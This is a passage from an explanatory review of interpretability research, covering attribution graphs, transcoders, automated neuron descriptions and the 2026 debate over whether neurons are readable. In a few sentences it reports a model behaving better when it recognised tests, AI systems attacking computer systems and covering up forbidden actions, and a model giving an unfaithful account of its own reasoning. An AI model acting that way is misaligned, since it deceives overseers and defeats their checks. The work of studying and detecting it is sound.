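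The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, and the usual measure can make the damage look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10 with the activations deleted, and 2.4 with the rebuilt ones. The autoencoder is then said to have "recovered" 95 percent of the loss. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, points out that a small change in loss matters far more when the loss is already low. Bushnaq estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

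A sparse autoencoder also shows only what the activations contain at one point, and not how the next layer uses them. A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward part and predicts its output, so its features replace the neurons' calculation. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

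ŷ(l) = Σ W(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k up to l

In this formula, ŷ(l) is the rebuilt output at layer l, a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, and W(k→l) holds the weights between them.

Cross-layer transcoder features can write to many layers at once, which shortens the diagrams because models often strengthen the same signal over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders contained a path of seven features about Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1. However, the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph hides this interaction if it also occurs in the original model.

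### A replacement that agrees half the time

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 percent, where 0 would be perfect. Ameisen and colleagues also trained a transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model, with 88 features active and an error of 11.5 percent.

They then ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of all its feed-forward parts. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text, because they included only ones that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Small errors at one layer also disturb the input to the next, so they accumulate. Haiku's replacement may not do as well, since its reconstruction error is nearly twice as large.

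A stand-in that disagrees so often with the original is a poor basis for explaining it, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They record the difference between the true and the rebuilt output at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant, called an error term. They also copy the attention patterns, meaning each head's blending proportions, from the original run. (They do the same with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations.)

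On that prompt, the corrected replacement produces exactly the same outputs as the original model. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because a transcoder with random weights would match just as well after the same correction. Its error terms would contain the whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues compare their correction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

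### Tracing and pruning

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. A feature s contributes

a(s) × w(s→t)

to a later feature t, where a(s) is its activation and w(s→t) is the total weight of the routes between them. The attribution graph draws each contribution as an arrow. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Error terms have arrows leading out of them but none leading in, so nobody can trace the influence any further back.

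The researchers calculate how much of the answer starts in error terms by rescaling the arrows into each node until their sizes add up to 1, then multiplying along every path. Suppose the output gets 70 percent of its input from one feature and 30 percent from an error term, and the feature gets 80 percent of its own input from the prompt and 20 percent from another error term. Then 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of the influence goes back to the prompt, and the other 44 percent starts in error terms.

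Ameisen and colleagues call the first number the replacement score. In one sample graph it was 0.61, so error terms supplied 39 percent of the influence. A graph of the same prompt made with ordinary transcoders scored 0.37. The completeness score, a more lenient measure, is the share of direct input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. The two graphs' completeness scores were 0.80 and 0.78.

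Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers therefore delete the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output, and count whatever they delete as error. For one prompt that ends in an acronym, they compared several settings:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning typically removes nine of every ten nodes and 499 of every 500 arrows. Even then, the diagram explaining one token of one answer often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

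### Grouping by hand

In the last stage, the researchers group related features into boxes by hand. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each for different contexts or capitalization. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers put all three in one box. Other boxes have names such as "say DA_" and "say DAG". The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

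Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these final diagrams. The diagrams leave out parts that the model needs but that are dull to look at, such as features for "this is a math problem". So the completeness and replacement scores apply only to graphs that few people could read.

The names are also broader than the features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. A box called "say during" would contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to test whether an explanation of one prompt applies to another.

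Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is their own rough judgement of how often they learned something, so it measures understanding more than faithfulness.

### Adding 36 and 59

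When the prompt is "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The diagram shows two main routes to this answer:

- Rough size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for adding two such numbers, which leads to "the sum is near 92".
- Last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for adding two such numbers, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

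The only number within six of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The fuller diagram has another route, of intermediate precision. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

The researchers call the features in the middle of each route lookup tables, because the model seems to have memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, as schoolchildren do. Some step of this kind is unavoidable. A feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so if p(a, b) is the total input for a + b,

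p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be above its threshold. At least one term on the right would then be above it too, so the feature would also be wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers, so the model uses the lookup tables instead.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the computation that produced "95" in this conversation and found the same features as for the shorter prompt. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process.

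Haiku's reply appears to be false as an account of the steps the model took, though it is understandable and anyone who was taught addition at school would find it plausible. It is also behaviourally faithful on this problem, since carrying the 1 gives 95.

The evidence for this is good, though some of it is weaker than it looks. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, and when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91. Carrying would also give 98 for 39 + 59 and 91 for 36 + 55, so these answers don't rule out carrying. Suppressing the last-digit features also left the "near 92" features mostly unchanged, which is better evidence against carrying because someone who carries the 1 can't work out the tens digit without the last digits.

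The lookup feature also works outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's volume number rises by one each year, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. This strongly supports the researchers' interpretation of the feature, because they had found it in plain sums and could use that interpretation to predict what would happen in a different kind of text.

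Addition is an unusually easy case for this method. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot exactly when each feature is active. Before making these plots, they had named features from examples of text and made numerous mistakes. For example, they thought the feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as the many gradations of refusing a request, which nobody can plot completely.

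### What the interventions check

Most of the evidence that the diagrams describe Haiku, and not just the replacement model, comes from changing features in Haiku itself. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the diagram has a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

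The researchers did something similar with rhyming poems. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were already active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Inserting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at this point in 25 other poems made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned a word, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for it.

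Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by comparing how strongly one feature influences another in the graph with how much removing the first feature changes the second. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the pairs of features in the same order. They then made the same changes to the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they differed more with every further layer. The sizes of the effects became badly wrong, and larger transcoders did worse. The graphs are therefore more reliable for steps between nearby layers than for effects that pass through many.

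The method also guarantees some of the agreement. To change a feature that writes to many layers, the researchers hold the feed-forward outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that any effect on features before that layer has to match the direct effects in the graph, and they give the most weight to changes in the model's answers. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layers that gave the largest effect. Such changes are a coarse test of the graphs, which give precise predictions for every arrow.

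The graphs and these interventions don't test why the model attends to one word and not another, because both keep the original attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended to this word because it followed "Aunt". When Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter B, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. For GPT-2's choice of names, the explanation was almost entirely about where the heads attend.

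The graphs also leave out inactive features. Features for familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, so the graph omits part of the reason for the answer. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, which required them to suspect it beforehand.

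Error terms can also hide the cause of a model's behavior. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe this problem with edge cases, which matters because people who want to misuse a model have a reason to write unusual prompts.

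### Transcoders for attention, or no transcoders at all

In later work on the gap in attention, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaced the attention parts of GPT-2 as well as the feed-forward parts. One transcoder finds features of the current word, another finds features of the earlier word, and a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each word. For example, a pair could show that a head attends to "Sally" because the current word is "Aunt" and the word before "Sally" was also "Aunt". About 10 to 20 features are active per token on each side. With 15 on each side, there are up to 225 pairs for every two positions and every head, so the explanation describes attention more accurately but is much longer.

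A more basic criticism is that the transcoder may be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons make sense by themselves. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately, but notes that this figure depends on the choice of thresholds, especially for weak activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

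A diagram made of the model's own neurons would need no error terms for a transcoder's mistakes, the largest measured inaccuracy in Anthropic's method, but it would probably be longer. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that Goodfire reported that dropping the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. In a model the size of CWM, the remaining 8 percent would be about 110,000 neurons at every position, compared with Haiku's 235 active features. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) also compared the two options, and their transcoders did substantially better than neurons on every measure they used.

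### Two laboratories change their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Neel Nanda, who also led the 2023 study of modular addition, gives the team's reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both its own and other people's. Most existing methods work poorly on the behaviour that now matters, which is that of large models acting in complex environments over long chains of reasoning. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to study some safety problems directly.

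Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and for the first half of the year mainly tried to reduce the reconstruction error. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says it was unclear what a lower but nonzero error meant for the team's goals. The researchers learned more when they tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that detectors built from a few features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

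The team's favourite example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but this was because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They needed to know which direction in its activations to remove, but not how the model recognises a test.

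Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

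Lindsey's reasons are about what is worth doing now, not whether faithful explanations are possible, and they are more valuable when a model reasons silently. DeepMind's disappointing results are only weak evidence about what is possible. The team says near-complete reverse-engineering feels far out of reach, but it can't rule out success with more time and investment. The poor results came mostly from one family of methods. Those methods may have failed because the features were the wrong parts to look for, as Cammarata would argue, or because models have no short description in any terms.

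One commenter on the DeepMind post, who linked to Hendrycks and Hiscott's article, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another drew the opposite lesson and objected to choosing research by its expected usefulness, because Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. DeepMind's team would reply that researchers can follow their curiosity as long as they regularly check their findings against a task with a measurable result. Such a check would catch a false explanation only if the error affected the result. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1, for example, would pass any test of the sum alone.

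## Sentences that describe single neurons, from GPT-2 XL to a 35-billion-parameter model

Ameisen and colleagues caught their mistakes in naming Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features by plotting each feature's response to every possible input, which is feasible only when there are few inputs. Such mistakes are easy to make. For example, someone who sees a neuron respond to ten wedding announcements could conclude that it responds to weddings, even if it responds to dates.

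For most features and neurons, researchers instead use the kind of test Korznikov and colleagues ran on their sparse model. A second language model, the simulator, reads only the description and a new text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The researchers compare these predictions with the real activations. They can also replace the real activations with the predictions and measure how much worse the network performs, which shows whether the errors matter.

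The simulator has no access to the neuron, so a description doesn't score higher just for sounding convincing. The test resembles the one that Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, with a language model in place of the person. A high score shows that a language model can use the description, but a person may do better or worse with it.

### GPT-2 XL in 2023

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this test to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the method, one model receives stretches of text together with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for this, and again as the simulator. The score is essentially a correlation:

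score = cov(s, a) / (σₛ σₐ)

Here s is the simulated activations, a is the real ones, cov is their covariance, and σ is a standard deviation. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they are unrelated. Correlation ignores scale. A simulator that predicts 2, 4 and 6 where the real activations are 1, 2 and 3 gets a perfect score, even though putting its predictions into the network would double the neuron's output.

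A little over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the same name that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. The method worked worse on larger models. Cammarata, who started the project, now says it found about 1.7 percent of neurons to be interpretable by its most generous measure.

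A low score can mean that GPT-4 described the neuron badly or that no short description fits it well. A short description might not fit because the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, or because it tracks a single concept that people have no word for. The 2023 results couldn't show which of these was true, but many researchers already suspected that neurons were the wrong units and turned to sparse autoencoders.

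Even a description with a perfect score would have been incomplete, because the descriptions covered which texts activate a neuron but not how its output affects the model. In OpenAI's example, the description "active on full stops" would fit both a neuron that causes later layers to start the next word with a capital letter and one that helps count sentences.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron is active on all the texts that refer to the described concept, and on no others. The second checked whether the neuron carries the concept to the rest of the network, so that changing the neuron changes how the network treats the concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 had the most confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The first test sets a harsh standard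 that few descriptions of anything would meet. The causal result is harder to dismiss, but we would also expect it if a dozen neurons carried the same concept and the experimenters changed only one of them.

### Replacing part of a layer with sentences

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, put predictions made from sentences into a working model, Pythia 160M. They replaced the feed-forward part of its sixth layer with a transcoder that has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at each token. They then replaced the transcoder's calculation of which features are active with these predictions.

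1. A language model read texts on which a feature was active and wrote one sentence about it.
2. Llama 3 8B read the sentence and a new text, and rated on a scale from zero to ten how active the feature should be on the last token. Paulo and Belrose took the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave to each.
3. They rescaled the ratings so that each feature was active about as often, and as strongly, as the real one.
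4. They kept the 32 highest values, multiplied them by the transcoder's output weights, and put the result into Pythia.

The rescaling matters a great deal. If G(r) is the share of Llama's ratings for a feature that are no higher than r, and F is the same function for the real activations, then the corrected value is

F⁻¹(G(r))

On each token, 32 of the 32,768 features are active, so an average feature is active on about one token in 1,024. The correction therefore sets all but roughly the top thousandth of Llama's ratings to zero.

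Paulo and Belrose measured the damage by finding the earlier version of Pythia, saved partway through its training, that had about the same loss.

| What happens in the sixth layer | Loss is like that of Pythia after |
|---|---|
| The transcoder replaces the neurons | 25% of its training |
| Sentences also predict every feature | 10 to 15% |
| The output is set to zero | about the same |
| Sentences predict the features, without rescaling | almost no training |

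So the sentences did about as well as deleting the layer's output. A simulator that predicted every feature was inactive would have done only slightly worse. A sparse autoencoder on the same layer gave similar results. Starting with the features whose sentences scored best did less damage than replacing the same number of features at random, so the scores carried some information about which sentences were better.

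The main problem was false positives. Llama correctly identified inactive features only about 80 percent of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly activate about 6,500 features on a typical token, when only 32 should be active. To reduce the false positives to 32, it would have to be right 99.9 percent of the time. The rescaling removes most of the false positives, but also many features that should have been active.

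A sentence such as "words about legal proceedings" may describe a feature's strongest examples well and still fail here, because it doesn't distinguish that feature from the hundreds of others related to the law. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the writer pairs of very similar features, so that it has to describe how they differ.

The experiment also had little data for calibration. It used Llama's ratings for only 10,000 tokens per feature, which would include about ten on which an average feature is active, so the cutoff for the top thousandth rests on very few examples. The rewritten model did beat the version with zeros when the researchers used the empirical distribution of activations as the target for the rescaling. They expect that ten times as many ratings would have a similar effect, but the experiment had already needed 327 million predictions, and they didn't have the resources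 to check.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

Paulo and Belrose described transcoder features because most researchers believed that neurons were too tangled to describe. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the evidence for that belief, argues in an October 2026 essay that researchers misread the evidence.

The best-known polysemantic neuron came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share. In another example, a network appeared to store the concept of a car in a combination of unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata looked again and found no later neuron that uses the combination.

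InceptionV1 also had a last layer in which almost no neuron made sense. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were readable too. In the small networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. The readability of the small networks is the most interesting result, because superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated concepts together.

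According to the essay, most apparently unrelated responses in language models come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses that branch off from its existing ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Besides the 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that have one main job, Cammarata estimates that about 7 percent have two related jobs and that 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

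(A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In most recent language models a neuron multiplies two numbers,

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the list in the residual stream, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second number can be negative, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The neuron then subtracts its output pattern from the stream instead of adding it, and the two signs can have different jobs.)

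Recursive generalization is an appealing idea, but it needs a test that it could fail. Some chain of associations connects most pairs of concepts, so a reader willing to follow such chains will find few truly polysemantic neurons. Weak activations make this harder to judge. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these count as one concept or three is partly a matter of taste. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) lists further evidence from the essay, including that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. This fits poorly with Korznikov and colleagues' result on a small story model, where an autoencoder recovered known neurons only roughly, although the models are very different.

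The essay spread widely, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Others disagreed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

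Hilton's and Cammarata's figures conflict less than they seem to, because a sentence can correctly describe a neuron's main function and leave nearly everything about its weights unexplained. A neuron in CWM reads from and writes to the residual stream through about 18,000 weights. Someone could have correct labels for 90 percent of the neurons and still understand very little of how the model turns a question into an answer.

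### Three figures from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Potts complained before Goodfire had published much data. Three weeks later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token.

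The 2.9 percent rise in loss from dropping weak activations was measured on this model. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the right token a probability about 6 percent lower.

This result shows that an explanation of an average prediction can ignore most activations. The 2.9 percent increase is modest, though some developers would use a lot of computing power to avoid it. The result does not mean that 92.2 percent of the neurons are useless, because the selection changes with every token, and a neuron that is weak on one may be among the strongest on the next. It also does not show that anyone can understand the activations that remain.

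Tigges and colleagues then had AI research agents investigate neurons and write descriptions of them. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron that responds to Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

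Random text makes this fairly easy. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a guide to Denver from a recipe, but would find it harder to tell whether the neuron also responds to Utah. The 95 percent figure also depends on how common the two kinds of passage are. Suppose that a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000 and that the judge is right 95 percent of the time about passages of either kind. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 where the neuron is active and wrongly pick out 4,995 others, so only about 2 percent of the judge's positive answers would be right. Paulo and Belrose's sentences failed for the same reason.

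The third figure comes from simulation and is the best evidence of the three. When the researchers deleted a neuron, the model got worse. When they put back activations that a simulator had predicted token by token from the description, the model recovered 73 percent of the damage that was possible to restore:

recovery = (damage without the neuron − damage with simulated activations) / most damage that could be restored

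This measures whether the errors affect the model, which a correlation does not. But the simulation covers only the neuron's strong activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where Tigges and colleagues locate most of its influence. The 73 percent is also a share of a ceiling. If the ceiling were 80 percent of all the damage, the simulation would have repaired 58 percent of the total.

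The agents could also use a description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A sceptic might reasonably give this more weight than the detection score, because a description that merely summarised the examples would not be expected to produce texts that activated the neuron more strongly than all of them. The result is still weak evidence about whether the neuron has other roles that the description missed.

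### Why the 2026 result looks so much better

Some of the apparent improvement, from useless descriptions in January 2025 to 73 percent right in November 2026, is probably real. Paulo and Belrose's sentences came from a model that was given a set of examples once, and an 8-billion-parameter model had to interpret those sentences. Goodfire's agents could run experiments and correct mistakes. Goodfire also described the model's own neurons, so there was no transcoder error.

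But the test was also much easier. Goodfire's 73 percent is for repairing one deleted neuron while the rest of the model works normally. Paulo and Belrose replaced all 32,768 features of a layer at once, so thousands of small errors reached the next layer together. They also had to predict the inactive features, which caused most of their errors. A simulation that covers only strong activations mostly avoids that difficulty.

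Replacing a whole layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with predictions from Goodfire's descriptions could settle the matter. If the real router still chose the experts, the simulator would have to predict the activations of 4,096 neurons for each token. A test on 10,000 tokens would take about 41 million predictions, an eighth as many as Paulo and Belrose made.

The choice of texts may matter as much as the size of the replacement. testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire's results are based on, and suggests trying the method on gibberish, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and odd tokens known to make models behave strangely. The post also proposes that any explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt. That standard is hard to meet with an explanation such as "this neuron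 responds to Colorado" when the text is about Colorado.

### What a neuron writes

A description of when a neuron is active may miss the neuron's effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active in a prompt about a password-cracking program and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, the Gospel's author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone, and an automated description of when it is active does not mention the name.

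Cammarata reports something similar about the *Titanic* neuron. Some of its responses seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", and the tool that judged them had checked only the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This helps with following a signal from layer to layer, since each layer could in principle have represented concepts differently.

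Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which confirms earlier findings that facts are spread out. However, most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so an explanation of how a model recalls one fact may be long but still understandable.

The 1 percent figure is lower than most researchers would have guessed a few years ago, but it measures something narrower than whether neurons are polysemantic. A neuron could add "John" in one text and, with the opposite sign, something unrelated in another, without ever adding both at once. That is manageable for a reader who has the prompt, but a sentence that describes the neuron for every prompt would have to be longer to cover both effects.

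In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after further training. This helped an auditor find behaviour that the training had hidden in the model. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. For both purposes, it was enough to read the neurons that had changed.

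### A smaller share of more neurons

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. In a forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the deletion experiment on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the increase in loss at Goodfire's 2.9 percent, rather than fixing the share of neurons to keep, and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to stay within that limit.

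The share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the smallest model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 percent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The same happened in all four families of dense models.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
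|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect ten-word description, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 190 hours to read the descriptions for a single token. That is far less than the well over a thousand years needed to do the arithmetic by hand, but it is still a long explanation. If CWM needed the same share of its neurons as the largest Gemma, it would need nearly 300,000 at every position, instead of the 110,000 that Goodfire's figure implied.

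Setting the budget at 2.9 percent of each model's loss makes large models look slightly worse than they are. A larger model usually has a lower loss, so its budget is smaller in absolute terms and it has to preserve its predictions more exactly. If every model had the same absolute budget, the number of neurons would probably rise more slowly, but it is unlikely to stop rising, given the 20-fold increase in Gemma.

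The study also found that Goodfire's 7.8 percent excludes the neurons in the shared expert, none of which Goodfire deleted. With those neurons included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the active neurons together and deleting the weakest reduces the share needed to stay within the same loss to 12 percent. This is a fairer figure for the model as a whole, and it is still much lower than the largest Gemma's.

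Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. Their strongest activations fall on unusually few different tokens, but each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. In Goodfire's model, the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the same may not be true there, and inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on it.

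### From readable neurons to readable circuits

Answering a particular question doesn't require reading all 286,000 descriptions. An explanation of why a model wrote "an" may need only a handful of neurons, just as a programmer can find out why a website rejects a password without reading the whole operating system.

In November 2025, researchers at the AI lab Transluce showed that circuits made of neurons can be small. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the task of matching verbs to singular and plural subjects, Transluce's neuron circuits were about as small and as faithful as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. Transluce also found groups of neurons that carry out intermediate steps when a model combines several facts. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that their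 transcoders were much better than neurons on every measure. The two results don't directly conflict, because Transluce traced influence through the network in a different way and compared neurons with a different kind of feature. But together they make the choice between neurons and features less clear than it seemed.

People chose the tasks in most of this work, and may have chosen ones with unusually simple circuits. Shilov and colleagues tried to avoid this by letting a program look for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without telling it what behaviour to look for. For each of ten million texts, they estimated how much each neuron influenced the model's most likely next token:

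influence = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of that token. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and searched the resulting network of links for tightly connected groups.

They tested each group on new texts by deleting neurons and measuring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, a number that is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. A group explains the contribution of certain layers to a prediction if it passes three tests:

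- deleting the group in those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7
- deleting all the neurons in those layers also gives at least 0.7
- deleting all the neurons in those layers except the group gives at most 0.2

(In the last two tests they also kept a few neurons that are influential on more than a fifth of all texts.)

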